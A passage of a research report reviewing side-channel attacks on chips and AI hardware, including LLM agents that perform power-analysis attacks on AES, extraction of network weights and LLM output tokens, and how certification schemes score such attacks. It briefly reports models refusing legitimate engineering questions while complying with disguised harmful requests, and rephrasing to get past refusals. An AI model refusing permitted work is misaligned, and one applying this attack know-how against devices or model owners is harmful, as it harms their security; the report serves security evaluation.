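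In SCAgent, the language model suggests channels, and Xu and colleagues expect some of its suggestions to be wrong. The system discards those that contradict the documentation, that an ordinary app couldn't measure, or that don't help tell activities apart. A different kind of model does the final sorting.

This works well on a phone because software can test a suggestion by calling a system function and reading the result. On a chip, somebody may have to open the package, position a probe and decide whether a poor result comes from the suggestion or from the measurement setup. Xu and colleagues exclude power use and electromagnetic emissions from their study, and say that physical side channels would need new measurements, noise models and feasibility checks.

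In *One Solves All*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to tell squarings from multiplications in power traces, which can be enough to recover an RSA key. It almost always failed without help. When the researchers added expert advice to the prompt, it succeeded at least once on each of 25 traces, seven real and 18 simulated.

Success at least once is a lenient standard. On the real traces, the best prompt worked in 20% to 90% of attempts, and the best prompt varied by device. Each attempt covered 36 operations, so one of the RSA traces, which contained 1,535, would have to be split into 43 pieces. At a 90% success rate per piece, the chance of getting all 43 right the first time would be about 1% if the errors were independent. Someone would have to find the pieces with errors and redo them.

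Later experiments gave the models more control. Waligóra (2025), in *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, connected two versions of GPT-4 to a real microcontroller. Both used power analysis to successfully attack AES encryption in three widely used software libraries, though the older version had to be given some tables. The models picked a suitable leakage rule and corrected some of their own programming mistakes. For decryption in two of the libraries, the older version couldn't finish the attack in one session, but the newer one could if given several examples.

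Waligóra had already set up the bench and written the functions that the models used for measurement and analysis. In one published transcript, the analysis function also had access to the correct value of the key byte and reported how highly the attack ranked it. An evaluator who knows the key gets this kind of feedback, but an outside attacker doesn't.

### Expertise built into the tools

An agent's success can depend heavily on what experts have built around it. *SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) describes an agent that tests devices under ISO/IEC 17825, the standard on which the FIPS side-channel tests are based. The agent combines a language model with specialised analysis tools and a knowledge base drawn from 155 documents. The user types one instruction in ordinary language, and the agent reports a verdict for each test, along with the relevant clause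 of the standard and the numbers that support the verdict.

Zhou and colleagues tried the agent on 13 real datasets from smartcards, microcontrollers and FPGAs. It succeeded between 87.7% and 94.6% of the time, depending on the language model, and took about four minutes per assessment. A plain agent never succeeded. One of the models, Kimi-K2.6, had scored 83.5% on the side-channel part of CESBench. If the plain agent used the same models, which seems likely, then knowledge of side-channel analysis wasn't enough to carry out the assessment.

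Experts had to choose the documents and build the tools, but only once. The person who types the instruction needs far less skill, much like a second attacker who works from a script. SCA-GPT could therefore lower the skill needed for routine analysis, even if much of the expertise came from its makers rather than the language model. It would help less with a product that its makers hadn't anticipated. The trial used datasets, so it is weak evidence about whether SCA-GPT helps people take the measurements.

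An agent may also be able to change its approach when a standard method fails. In *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) had an agent analyse an FPGA running a version of AES whose design makes the power signal very noisy. Correlation power analysis produced a correlation of only about 0.11, which the researchers considered insignificant. The agent then switched to another method and reached correlations above 0.318 for all 16 bytes of the cipher's internal state, which is progress towards an attack but not the same as recovering the key.

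### Mathematical attacks

AI has made faster progress on the mathematics of cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

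The HAWK case is good evidence that language models can handle the mathematics in side-channel attacks. Some attacks, including the one on Google's Titan key, depend on that mathematics.

But a model attacking HAWK can read the complete design from the start and test its ideas by proof or calculation. How a particular chip leaks isn't written down anywhere, so somebody has to measure it. The measurements may be poor because of, for example, a badly placed probe or an unnoticed difference between two versions of a microcontroller. Even a model excellent at mathematics may not recognise either problem from the data alone.

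The HAWK result also provides little evidence about beginners, because the model worked with a researcher and nobody compared what people with different levels of skill could achieve with it.

### Where the claim of a lower threshold comes from

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents and security, says that agents lower the knowledge threshold and cites a system called AgentSCA as an example. The system comes from Yaman's 2023 master's thesis, *AgentSCA*. Yaman hoped that language models would reduce the time and experience an analyst needs, but didn't measure whether they did.

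Yaman compared several ways of preparing a language model for side-channel work. On a test of ten short questions about the subject, the model answered five correctly when given no examples and all ten after further training with human feedback. The test scored the model's own answers and didn't compare people who had access to the model with people who didn't.

The person giving the instructions was also an expert. When the expert only described the task, the agent wrote code that attacked the wrong step of AES. It did better after the expert showed it a correct program for the same attack, but someone who could write that program would have little need for the agent.

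Yaman used the feedback-trained version to generate code that recovered an AES key from fewer than 2,000 traces. Yaman also tried to attack the Edge TPU, a Google chip that runs neural networks in small devices. Yaman lists successful attacks on both targets among the thesis's contributions, but writes in the discussion that the system could not yet successfully attack the Edge TPU. Yaman concludes that human expertise is still necessary to interpret complex data.

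AgentSCA isn't good evidence for the survey's claim, because an expert guided the agent throughout and the agent failed on the AI chip. The claim may well be true of current models, though, which are far more capable than those of 2023.

### People working with a model

Waligóra concludes that a non-expert with a language model could attack common encryption libraries. Zhou and colleagues say much the same about ChatGPT combined with their expert advice. Neither study tested this with non-experts. The researchers appear to have inferred it from how little they had to tell the model, but an expert who types a short instruction still knows what to ask for and can tell when an answer looks wrong.

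The closest evidence about people comes from a contest in which participants used AI to attack chip designs. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) review the contest study, *Lowering the Bar*, in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*. They report that competitors with minimal hardware expertise found weaknesses and inserted serious Trojans (hidden malicious changes), including some that made the design leak information through a side channel. According to NYU Tandon, Karri's engineering school, Karri is also the study's senior author, so the review is not an independent check on it.

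Adding a leak to a design is quite different from measuring one in a finished chip. A chip design is written in code, which language models handle well, and a competitor can simulate the result without touching any hardware. The contest shows that people with little hardware background can add a leak with a model's help, but not how much the model helped, since there seems to have been no comparison group working without AI.

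Contests may also be getting worse at measuring skill. HackTheSilicon, another hardware-security competition, requires entrants to show that they understand the hardware's security, so that they can't succeed just by comparing two versions of a design. *AttackonCTF* (2026) warns that recent language models undermine this protection. If so, an entrant's success is weaker evidence of what they understand, although it might still show what they can do with an AI assistant.

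A beginner may also run into refusals. Knechtel and colleagues describe HarmChip, a test in which models refused legitimate engineering questions that contained alarming words but complied with disguised harmful requests. An expert can probably rephrase a refused question more easily than a beginner can. If so, refusals could make an assistant more useful to experts than to beginners.

ENISA treats the ability to implement a newly published attack as a mark of an expert, so it is particularly relevant whether language models can help with this task. eShard reports on its blog that a programming session with a language model reproduced a published attack in an hour and improved on the original by 33%. The target was a public set of traces from a device protected by masking and shuffling.

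However, the attack dated from 2021, and the traces were ready to download. eShard is also a security company whose staff presumably know more about side channels than the proficient attacker in ENISA's table.

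## What have side-channel attacks recovered from AI hardware?

Side-channel attacks have recovered nearly complete architectures from AI hardware, but only small parts of the weights. They have also recovered some of users' inputs and some of the words a language model produces. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device.

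The attacker in these studies usually has the device in hand and can record it for days if necessary. Most of the studies use classical statistics instead of machine-learning profiling, so they are better evidence of what leaks than of whether AI makes the attacks easier.

### Architecture

The best-known early attack is CSI-NN, which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues published in 2019. They used electromagnetic signals and timing to attack networks on two small microcontrollers. According to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), the attack recovered the number and size of the layers and the weights of simple networks, and some weights of convolutional networks, which are often used for images. *TPUXtract* also reports that the attack missed some details, including the biases (constants that a network adds to its sums), and failed to extract the weights on the 32-bit microcontroller.

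In many later attacks, the attacker trained a model on recordings of known architectures and then checked which of them the target resembled. Kurian and colleagues point out that such attacks fail if the target's architecture wasn't in the training set. They see a similar limit in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), which used timing and electromagnetic signals to tell networks apart on an embedded GPU.

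Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, the Google chip that Yaman's language-model system had failed to attack. They compared the target's trace with fresh recordings of possible layers, one layer at a time, instead of using machine-learning profiling. On 18 networks with between 28 and 242 layers, they identified 99.91% of the layer settings correctly on average. The mistakes were small; in one network, they mistook a layer with 965 nodes for one with 963.

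Each comparison needs only one trace, but a layer can have 5,530 possible configurations. Working through them takes about three hours of machine time per layer. At that rate, the smallest of the 18 networks would take three and a half days and the largest about a month.

The attacker must know which software runs the model and be able to load their own models onto the same board and record those too. They don't need to know the chip's internal design or see the model's output. Kurian and colleagues carried out the attack with a professional electromagnetic workstation. NC State, their university, says they reported the weakness to Google.

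The 99.91% figure also excludes some connections between layers. In many networks, some layers combine the output of the previous layer with that of a much earlier one. Kurian and colleagues could detect the combination but not always which earlier layer was involved, so they assumed the attacker would guess it correctly. A wrong guess did not stop them from identifying later layers.

Desktop GPUs also leak a network's architecture. Kurian and colleagues cite a 2022 attack on four Nvidia graphics cards in which Maia and others recovered the network's overall layout but the detailed settings of only one type of layer.

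A model's architecture is often public, as Qaiss and colleagues note, so recovering it may mainly help a thief prepare an attack on the weights.

### Inputs and outputs

*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec et al., 2026) describes an earlier template attack that used an FPGA's power consumption to try to reconstruct the image it was processing. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad et al.) tries to recover inputs to the Edge TPU from its electromagnetic emissions. The paper notes that edge devices often handle biometric data and medical images.

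People sometimes run a language model on their own device to keep their questions private. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tested how private this is, using a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small public model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers assume that the attacker has a reference device running the same model and uses it to train a neural network to recognise tokens from the electromagnetic signal. This applies machine-learning profiling to a user's words instead of a key.

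Alhalawani and colleagues chose 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression", and recorded 120,750 traces with a high-end oscilloscope. Their network identified the right word from a new trace 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Far fewer traces would still have been useful to an attacker, since the network was right 66% of the time with 100 training traces per word and 89% of the time with 250.

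A second version of the attack can identify any of the model's 128,256 tokens. It estimates the hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers from which the model computes its next token. For the 50 words in the training data, it ranked the right token first 94.3% of the time. For other words, the right token was among the top 100 guesses in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54. An attacker would therefore often learn the subject but not the exact word. For example, in an intermediate version of the attack, recordings of "clinic" led to guesses such as "doctor" and "patient". Alhalawani and colleagues also used the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the general meaning of users' prompts.

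The test conditions favoured the attack. In the main experiment, every prompt had the same form, so the target word always came second in the answer. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and the device signalled when the relevant calculation was taking place. Alhalawani and colleagues used this signal to prepare the traces behind their results, though they don't assume that a real attacker would have it. The training and test traces also came from the same set of recordings, so accuracy might fall on a different device, as it can with cryptographic chips.

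The results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. Eight networks that took the raw traces were right only 5% to 7% of the time, including one with more than a billion parameters. After a standard conversion of the signal, a ready-made image-recognition network reached 97.2% accuracy. An attacker could download that network instead of designing one. However, someone who tried only raw traces might have concluded that the device hardly leaked.

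### Weights

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how the running sum would affect the side-channel signal, and compare the prediction with the measurements. Correlation power analysis recovers AES keys in much the same way.

Kurian and colleagues list an attack on an FPGA that recovered the weights of the first two layers of a convolutional network running on a commercial AMD-Xilinx design. Other attacks on FPGAs recovered the weights of binary networks, in which each weight has only two possible values.

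*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at a security conference in 2025) reports the first extraction of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The researchers attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which carry embedded GPUs, while the boards ran versions of the image-recognition network EfficientNet-B0.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weight | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integer |
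| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Recording time | 10 days | 1 day |

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 15 million traces for the Jetson Nano. Whichever figure is right, the attack recovered less than 1% of the network's millions of parameters.

Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, has physical access and owns an identical board to learn from. They used a high-end oscilloscope and an electromagnetic probe. After the recording, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to compute. At that speed, a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The researchers say that extracting the full model was beyond their computing resources but not those of a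 well-funded company or state.

Newer GPUs do much of their AI work in Tensor Cores, circuits designed for multiplying matrices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network that used these circuits on a Jetson Orin Nano. The attacker had to choose the network's inputs.

Kraken gives two different averages for the number of traces needed, 100,000 and 300,000, and contrasts them with the millions needed in BarraCUDA. But for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, BarraCUDA needed only about 300,000 on average. Kraken's improvement may therefore be smaller than the comparison suggests, although it dealt with a faster clock and more parallel calculations. By combining several leaks of the same weight, Kraken recovered one weight with just over 10,000 traces.

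The Kraken team also attacked a desktop GPU, an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, using an antenna and a radio receiver a metre away, with glass in between. They tried to recover one weight in each of three parts of the model, which has about a billion weights, and assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights in each case. After two million traces, the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth out of 5,106 candidates. The researchers conclude that the leak is real but that exploiting it is "not yet practical".

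An attacker might not need to extract all billion weights. Many developers adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights. Kraken points out that an attacker who already has the public model would only have to extract the additional weights.

*Guess My Weight* is the closest match to the profiled attacks that labs score. For it, Fillo and colleagues recorded 50,000 traces from a microcontroller running networks with known random weights, then used what they learned from these to attack an unknown weight. They used an entry-level measurement kit, far simpler than the benches used on GPUs.

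The attack recovered all 32 bits of one weight. Over 100 repetitions with randomly chosen traces, it succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. When it used the traces in the order they were recorded, however, it kept choosing a wrong value until it had 446. The most persistent wrong values were simple fractions of the right one, such as a half or a quarter.

Fillo and colleagues attacked one weight in a network of only 67, or about 1.5% of the weights. That weight was unusually convenient to attack because the chip used it in its first multiplication and the attacker could choose the number it was multiplied by. The researchers trained their templates and ran the attack on the same physical board, and they left deeper layers for future work. Their templates were classical, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neural network would make the attack easier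 for a less skilled person.

### Why weights are harder to recover than keys

Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also wrote BarraCUDA, asked whether attacks like these could ever be extended to a whole network. They simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and receives measurements that contain exactly what the leakage rule predicts, with no noise. A real attacker would always have less information.

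| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Counted as 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000, for a working copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000, for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | 200,000 were not enough |

A working copy here means one that classifies images about as accurately as the original. Recovering the exact weights is much harder, and even 150,000 traces were not enough to do it for the eight-layer network.

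A network's depth affects how hard it is to copy more than its size does. The attack failed on ResNet-18, which has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers. Within VGG-11, an approximate copy of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

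One reason is that the data become less varied in deeper layers. A cipher scrambles its data, so different inputs keep producing very different values inside the chip. But an image network turns thousands of cat pictures into the single answer "cat", discarding the differences between them along the way. The attacker needs those differences to tell a right guess from a wrong one. In the extreme case, the input to a weight is always zero, so the weight never affects the calculation and no number of traces can reveal it.

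This also makes some earlier results a poor guide to real models. BarraCUDA's target had random weights instead of trained ones. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated networks with random weights, the values in the deeper layers either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero. From the fourth or fifth layer on, the attack got every weight wrong. It got much further into a trained network, and further still when the inputs were real images instead of random numbers.

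The other reason is rounding. Many networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The gaps between the available numbers widen as the numbers grow, from about 0.001 between 1 and 2 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

At each step, the device adds the product of a weight w and an input x to the running sum z:

new z = z + w × x

Suppose z is 8 and x is 0.01. A weight of 0.2 would add 0.002, and a weight of 0.3 would add 0.003. Both sums round to 8, so the attacker can't use this input to tell the two weights apart.

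The problem grows as the sum gets larger. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with the nearest other value the format allows. The two gave the same result for about a quarter of the inputs when the weight came first in a sum and about half when it came second. For weights late in a long sum, the share approached 100%.

Fillo and colleagues attacked a first weight, so there was no earlier sum to cause this kind of rounding. According to Qaiss and colleagues, though, first weights are hard to recover for a different reason, because doubling or halving the guess barely changes the predicted signal. That fits the wrong answers Fillo and colleagues got.

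### Exact and approximate copies

The copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 traces matched the original's accuracy of about 84%, even though many of its weights were slightly wrong.

Rounding hides both a weight's exact value and an attacker's mistakes in recovering it. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running sums were identical to the originals within a few steps. Many networks also replace negative values with zero between layers, which removes the error if the right and wrong values are both negative.

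An approximate copy can also help with other attacks. A copy made from 5,000 traces was as useful as the original for creating adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The researchers also needed less training data to come close to the original's accuracy when they kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest.

More traces did not always produce a better copy. With 6,000 or 7,000 traces, accuracy dropped because the attack had reversed the signs of the weights for one type of image. The researchers recognised the problem and corrected it with a few labelled examples, but a beginner might not have known what had gone wrong.

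All these figures assume perfect measurements. Even a little noise raised the number of traces needed for a working copy of the eight-layer network from thousands to hundreds of thousands. To estimate a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the BarraCUDA attack and adjusted the noise until the results were similar. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second's.

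Like BarraCUDA, that simulation supplied the correct earlier weights at each step, so mistakes couldn't build up. Qaiss and colleagues then attacked a trained network without supplying those weights. With the same noise and the same number of traces (more than ten million), they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer exactly and 1.74% of the second.

This is strong evidence that the present attacks won't simply scale up, especially to large language models, which can have around 100 layers. But the noise level is an indirect estimate from one measuring bench, and the study covers only correlation attacks on 16-bit floating-point weights. It did not simulate a profiled attack. Qaiss and colleagues say integer weights may be easier to recover, and Kraken's recovery of a full layer of 8-bit weights suggests the same. Qaiss and colleagues expect that recovering a full model in practice will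 take new techniques, not just better measurements and more traces.

### Protections

Horvath and colleagues notified Nvidia about BarraCUDA. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice may work in a data centre, but it does little for a company that sells cameras or drones containing its model, because the attacker may be a customer.

Technical protections mostly come from cryptography. *BarraCUDA* discusses masking, shuffling the order of the multiplications, shielding and added noise, but doesn't test them. Masking would slow the device down, which could be a problem for real-time systems. *Kraken* recommends metal shielding against attacks from a distance, but shielding helps less against someone who can open the device.

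BarraCUDA also suggests changing the calculation itself, so that each sum starts with the secret bias instead of zero. The attacker would then have to guess two 16-bit numbers together, which raises the number of possibilities from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. The change would not work for the 8-bit networks the paper attacks, which store their biases in a different format.

*No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes retrofitting the Edge TPU with side-channel protection. It cites an accelerator by Maji, Banerjee and colleagues that has protection built into the hardware, using a form of masking.

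To measure how well a protection works against these attacks, researchers would need to report how many traces the same attacker needs with and without it, and how much of the model still leaks. BarraCUDA includes one such comparison, though for an ordinary setting rather than a protection. When the Jetson Orin Nano processed 16 inputs at once instead of one, the attack still worked, but the number of traces needed rose from about 300,000 to 500,000, and recording and aligning them took five days instead of two.

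### What the studies disclose about effort

The papers contain much of the information needed to score these attacks as a lab would. The main gap is the attackers' experience and working hours, which none of the studies appears to report. The times they do report are for recording and computing, which can run overnight unattended.

The papers contain indirect signs of skill. BarraCUDA had to work out how Nvidia's unpublished software carries out its calculations, and it produced an analysis program at least five times faster than an existing one. Kurian and colleagues had to discover basic facts about the Edge TPU that Google doesn't disclose. This looks like expert work, but the papers don't show whether a less experienced team could have done it more slowly, or could repeat it from a script.

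The table lists what each study discloses about the other rating factors.

| Study | Time | Knowledge assumed | Devices | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUXtract | About 3 hours of machine time per layer | The software environment, but not the architecture or chip design | One board, which also runs the attacker's own models | Professional electromagnetic workstation |
| BarraCUDA | Up to 10 days of recording, then 5 to 6 minutes of computing per weight | The architecture | The target and an identical board to learn from | High-end oscilloscope and probe |
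| Kraken, embedded GPU | Number of traces | The architecture; the attacker chooses the inputs | Model of board | High-end oscilloscope and probe |
| Kraken, desktop GPU | Number of traces | The architecture and seven neighbouring weights | Model of graphics card | Antenna and radio receiver |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Number of traces | The public model, including its weights | The target and a reference device | High-end oscilloscope and probe |
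| Fillo and colleagues | Number of traces | The architecture; the attacker chooses the input | A second device in theory, but one board in the experiment | Entry-level measurement kit |
| Qaiss and colleagues | About 2,400 GPU-hours for the attempt on ResNet-18 | The architecture and the exact leakage rule | None (simulation) | A server with one GPU |

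## Does the smartcard scoring fit AI hardware?

The smartcard scoring fits the cryptographic keys on an AI chip well but the model running on the chip poorly. A recovered key either works or doesn't, whereas a lab would need a rule for how good a stolen copy of a model has to be to count as a success. The smartcard table also gives almost no credit for the guards and locked doors around a data centre. Other published scales fill some of these gaps, though each suits only some AI devices.

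### How much of a model counts as stolen?

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) is the rating guide for payment terminals and similar equipment. It treats an attack as complete only when the attacker gains access to an asset, something the product is supposed to protect. BarraCUDA recovered less than 1% of a network's parameters, and it is debatable whether that counts as access to the model.

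Smartcard labs can stop an attack early if they can explain how an attacker would finish it, but this would be risky for attacks that try to recover a model's weights. In the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, deeper layers were much harder to recover, so a lab that extrapolated from the first layer would probably underestimate how hard the whole attack is.

Requiring an exact copy would be too strict, since a copy with many slightly wrong weights can classify images as well as the original. A better threshold might be accuracy on test data that the attacker hasn't seen. The lab would also have to limit how much training data the attacker may use to repair the copy, because someone with enough data could train a decent model without any side-channel measurements.

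The score would also depend on the model being extracted. TPUXtract needs about three hours of machine time per layer. ENISA's security-box guide divides unattended time by three, because a machine can run 24 hours a day and a person works eight. Extracting the smallest network in that study would count as 28 working hours, which scores 3 points for exploitation. The largest would count as 242 hours and score 7. The chip and the method are the same in both cases, so labs would need to agree on reference models before they could compare chips.

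### A thief may need only one device

Smartcards often protect keys that many cards share, while connected devices more often have their own key. An AI model is more like a shared smartcard key. If a company sells 10,000 cameras with the same model, someone who extracts it from one camera has the model from all of them.

Under ENISA's smartcard rules, an attack earns no exploitation points when the attack script already contains a secret shared by every copy of the product. If a lab applied this rule to model weights, the score would come entirely from identification. For example, if several kinds of expert needed more than four months to extract a model, using a specialised bench and public information, the attack would score 6 points for time, 7 for expertise and 3 for equipment. The total of 16 barely reaches the basic band, and the product would fail at AVA_VAN.3.

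This low score is defensible, because anyone can use the stolen model once the thief publishes it. But it would seem odd compared with the score for a key that attackers must extract separately from each device. An attack on users' inputs would also require new measurements for each victim, so the skill needed to repeat it would still matter.

### Skill, secrecy, samples and access

**Expertise.** BarraCUDA required both signal analysis and reverse-engineering Nvidia's unpublished software. If a lab considered these strictly different fields, it could rate the attack "multiple expert" instead of "expert", adding 2 points in each phase where both are needed. ENISA's examples don't make clear how to classify someone who knows GPUs and neural networks but has little experience measuring chips. AI hardware needs its own descriptions of the skill levels.

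**Knowledge of the product.** Many models have a public architecture, but the hardware they run on can be hard to understand. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how Nvidia's security system works from scattered information, since only the kernel module, a part of the driver software, is open source. It uses reasoned speculation for components that its experiments couldn't reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, another study, calls the system "difficult to inspect".

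An attacker who works out such a design from public sources scores 0 for knowledge, and the effort counts toward time and expertise instead. An AI assistant could plausibly help with this work, but a lab that started from Nvidia's confidential documents would skip it and couldn't measure how much the assistant helped.

The smartcard table gives 0 points to an attack that needs fewer than ten samples of the target, whether the target is a cheap development board or a data-centre GPU. PSA Certified asks labs to consider the time and cost of getting a device as well as the number needed, although its table has no separate points for price. Edge boards tend to let users run their own models, so an attacker can often learn from an ordinary board and avoid the points added for needing a special sample.

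The smartcard table has no row for how long an attacker can stay near the target undetected, because someone who steals a bank card can measure it at home. The general Common Criteria method has such a row, called window of opportunity, and so does the security-box guide. A data-centre operator could reasonably object to any score that left it out.

A lab tests one version of a product, but AI companies may replace a model or its software within months. Even a much more stable product can change during an evaluation. Nvidia (2025) revised the security target for a piece of car software repeatedly between October 2024 and December 2025, once because the product version had changed. A software update might also stop an attacker's script from working without fixing the chip's underlying leak.

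### GlobalPlatform's criticism

GlobalPlatform is an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and connected devices. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs its group on attacks, lists several problems with the smartcard method in the presentation *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. The method focuses on physical attacks because smartcard software is fairly simple. For connected devices, remote attacks are generally of much greater interest, and the worst outcome is an attack that spreads easily to many devices. O'Donoghue also says the method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts.

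One slide describes a published attack that chained four software flaws to break into a secure area of Qualcomm's processors. O'Donoghue scores each flaw at 6 to 8 points for identification, based on one expert with standard equipment working for up to a week or a month. ENISA's current table would give each flaw 8 or 9. If each flaw took a week to identify, the chain would fit within a month and score 9, one point more than a single flaw. Adding the four scores would give 32, but that would count the same expert and computer four times.

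PSA Certified has a similar example, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to get past its start-up check. The attack scores 20 points if one disturbance is enough and 23 if it takes two. The difference comes entirely from the time needed to repeat the attack. The example gives 6 points for a week's work, but PSA Certified's own table gives 4, so the two-disturbance score should be 21. One extra point seems little for a second line of defence, though it happens to be enough here to move the attack beyond what a Level 3 device has to resist.

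A score can also leave out the first part of an attack. PSA Certified assumes that the attacker can already run hostile code in the ordinary part of the device and gives no points for that step. For AI hardware, a lab would have to decide whether to score getting into the data centre or assume the attacker has already done it.

O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time needed to find a flaw and exploit it, but gives no scoring rule. Listing it there makes sense if agents mainly save experts time. If they also let less skilled people do the work, a lab that adjusted only the time score would miss the drop in required skill.

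The presentation also separates general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular type of product. This distinction would be useful for AI hardware because an AI assistant may be good at applying the standard methods but have little information about an undocumented accelerator.

O'Donoghue also gives the main reply to these criticisms, which is that people use the smartcard method beyond its intended purpose because few other methods are established and accepted. GlobalPlatform itself does this in PSA Certified's attack guide, which it publishes. The guide takes its points directly from the smartcard table but allows for changing them if they prove unsuitable. A shared scale makes results easier to compare, as long as labs don't assume that 20 points on a GPU means the same as 20 points on a bank card.

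### A scale for equipment in a protective box

The security-box guide covers equipment with a protective enclosure, such as a payment terminal that detects when someone opens it. The lab scores samples on their condition as well as their number. A non-functional sample, useful for studying the casing, scores 1 point. A working sample without the real keys scores 2, and one ready for real use scores 4. The lab multiplies these points by 1.5 for two samples, by 2 for three or four, and by up to 5 for more than ten.

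This distinction fits AI hardware because anyone with enough money can buy a GPU to practise on, but only the owner has one loaded with the secret model.

The guide also gives up to 4 points for access during identification and 5 during exploitation. Access without any risk of detection scores 0, and an attack that needs at least a week near the target gets the maximum. The guide doesn't cover access lasting between a day and a week. Because the score depends mostly on the length of access, a day beside a server in a shared office could get the same points as a day inside a guarded data centre.

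We can compare the two tables using a hypothetical attack that recovers a key from an edge device. The attacker practises on two boards at home, then attacks one device in use.

| Factor | Identification, then exploitation | Smartcard points | Security-box points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month, then under a day | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 |
| Expertise | Expert, then proficient | 5 + 2 | 2 + 1 |
| Knowledge | Public in both phases | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
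| Devices | Two practice boards, then one device in use | 0 + 0 | 3 + 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised in both phases | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Access | No risk of detection | Not scored | 0 + 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 22 |

The smartcard total is in the basic band. The security-box total is in the enhanced-basic band, which runs from 16 to 24.5 on the security-box scale. If the device in use were in a data centre and the attacker needed several hours beside it, the security-box total would rise to 25, which is in the moderate band, but the smartcard total would stay at 20.

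If an AI assistant let a proficient person devise the attack, the smartcard score would fall by 3 points to 17 and stay in the basic band. The security-box score for the data-centre version would fall by only 1 point, to 24, but would drop a band. The security-box table therefore accounts for access better but shows changes in skill less clearly.

### Scales for connected devices and data centres

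PSA Certified tests the root of trust, the small set of hardware and software that the rest of a connected device relies on for its security. A device must resist every attack that scores up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4. Level 2 counts a physical attack only if the attacker doesn't have to repeat it on each target, for example because it extracts a key that all the devices share. Level 3 or 4 would therefore better suit an AI camera or sensor that strangers can get hold of. The tests would cover the keys protecting a stored model, but not leakage while the device runs the model.

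SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, gives developers a common list of security functions to claim, such as encrypted storage and resistance to physical attackers. Most PSA Certified evaluations now follow it, and PSA Certified says devices submitted under SESIP must deal with the same attacks. SESIP could suit edge AI devices built from several suppliers' parts. It adds little for measuring skill, because PSA Certified's SESIP evaluations use the same kind of points.

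RAND, a US research organisation, takes a different approach for companies with valuable models. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, says the report identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates how feasible each is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to state operations with huge resources.

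The levels describe a whole organisation's defences, including controls on who can enter the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines the highest level as protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites at that level, but says their fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

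RAND's framework also includes side channels. In a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the attacker uses a side channel to steal a key that gives access to the model's weights. A smartcard lab could test for this attack with its current methods.

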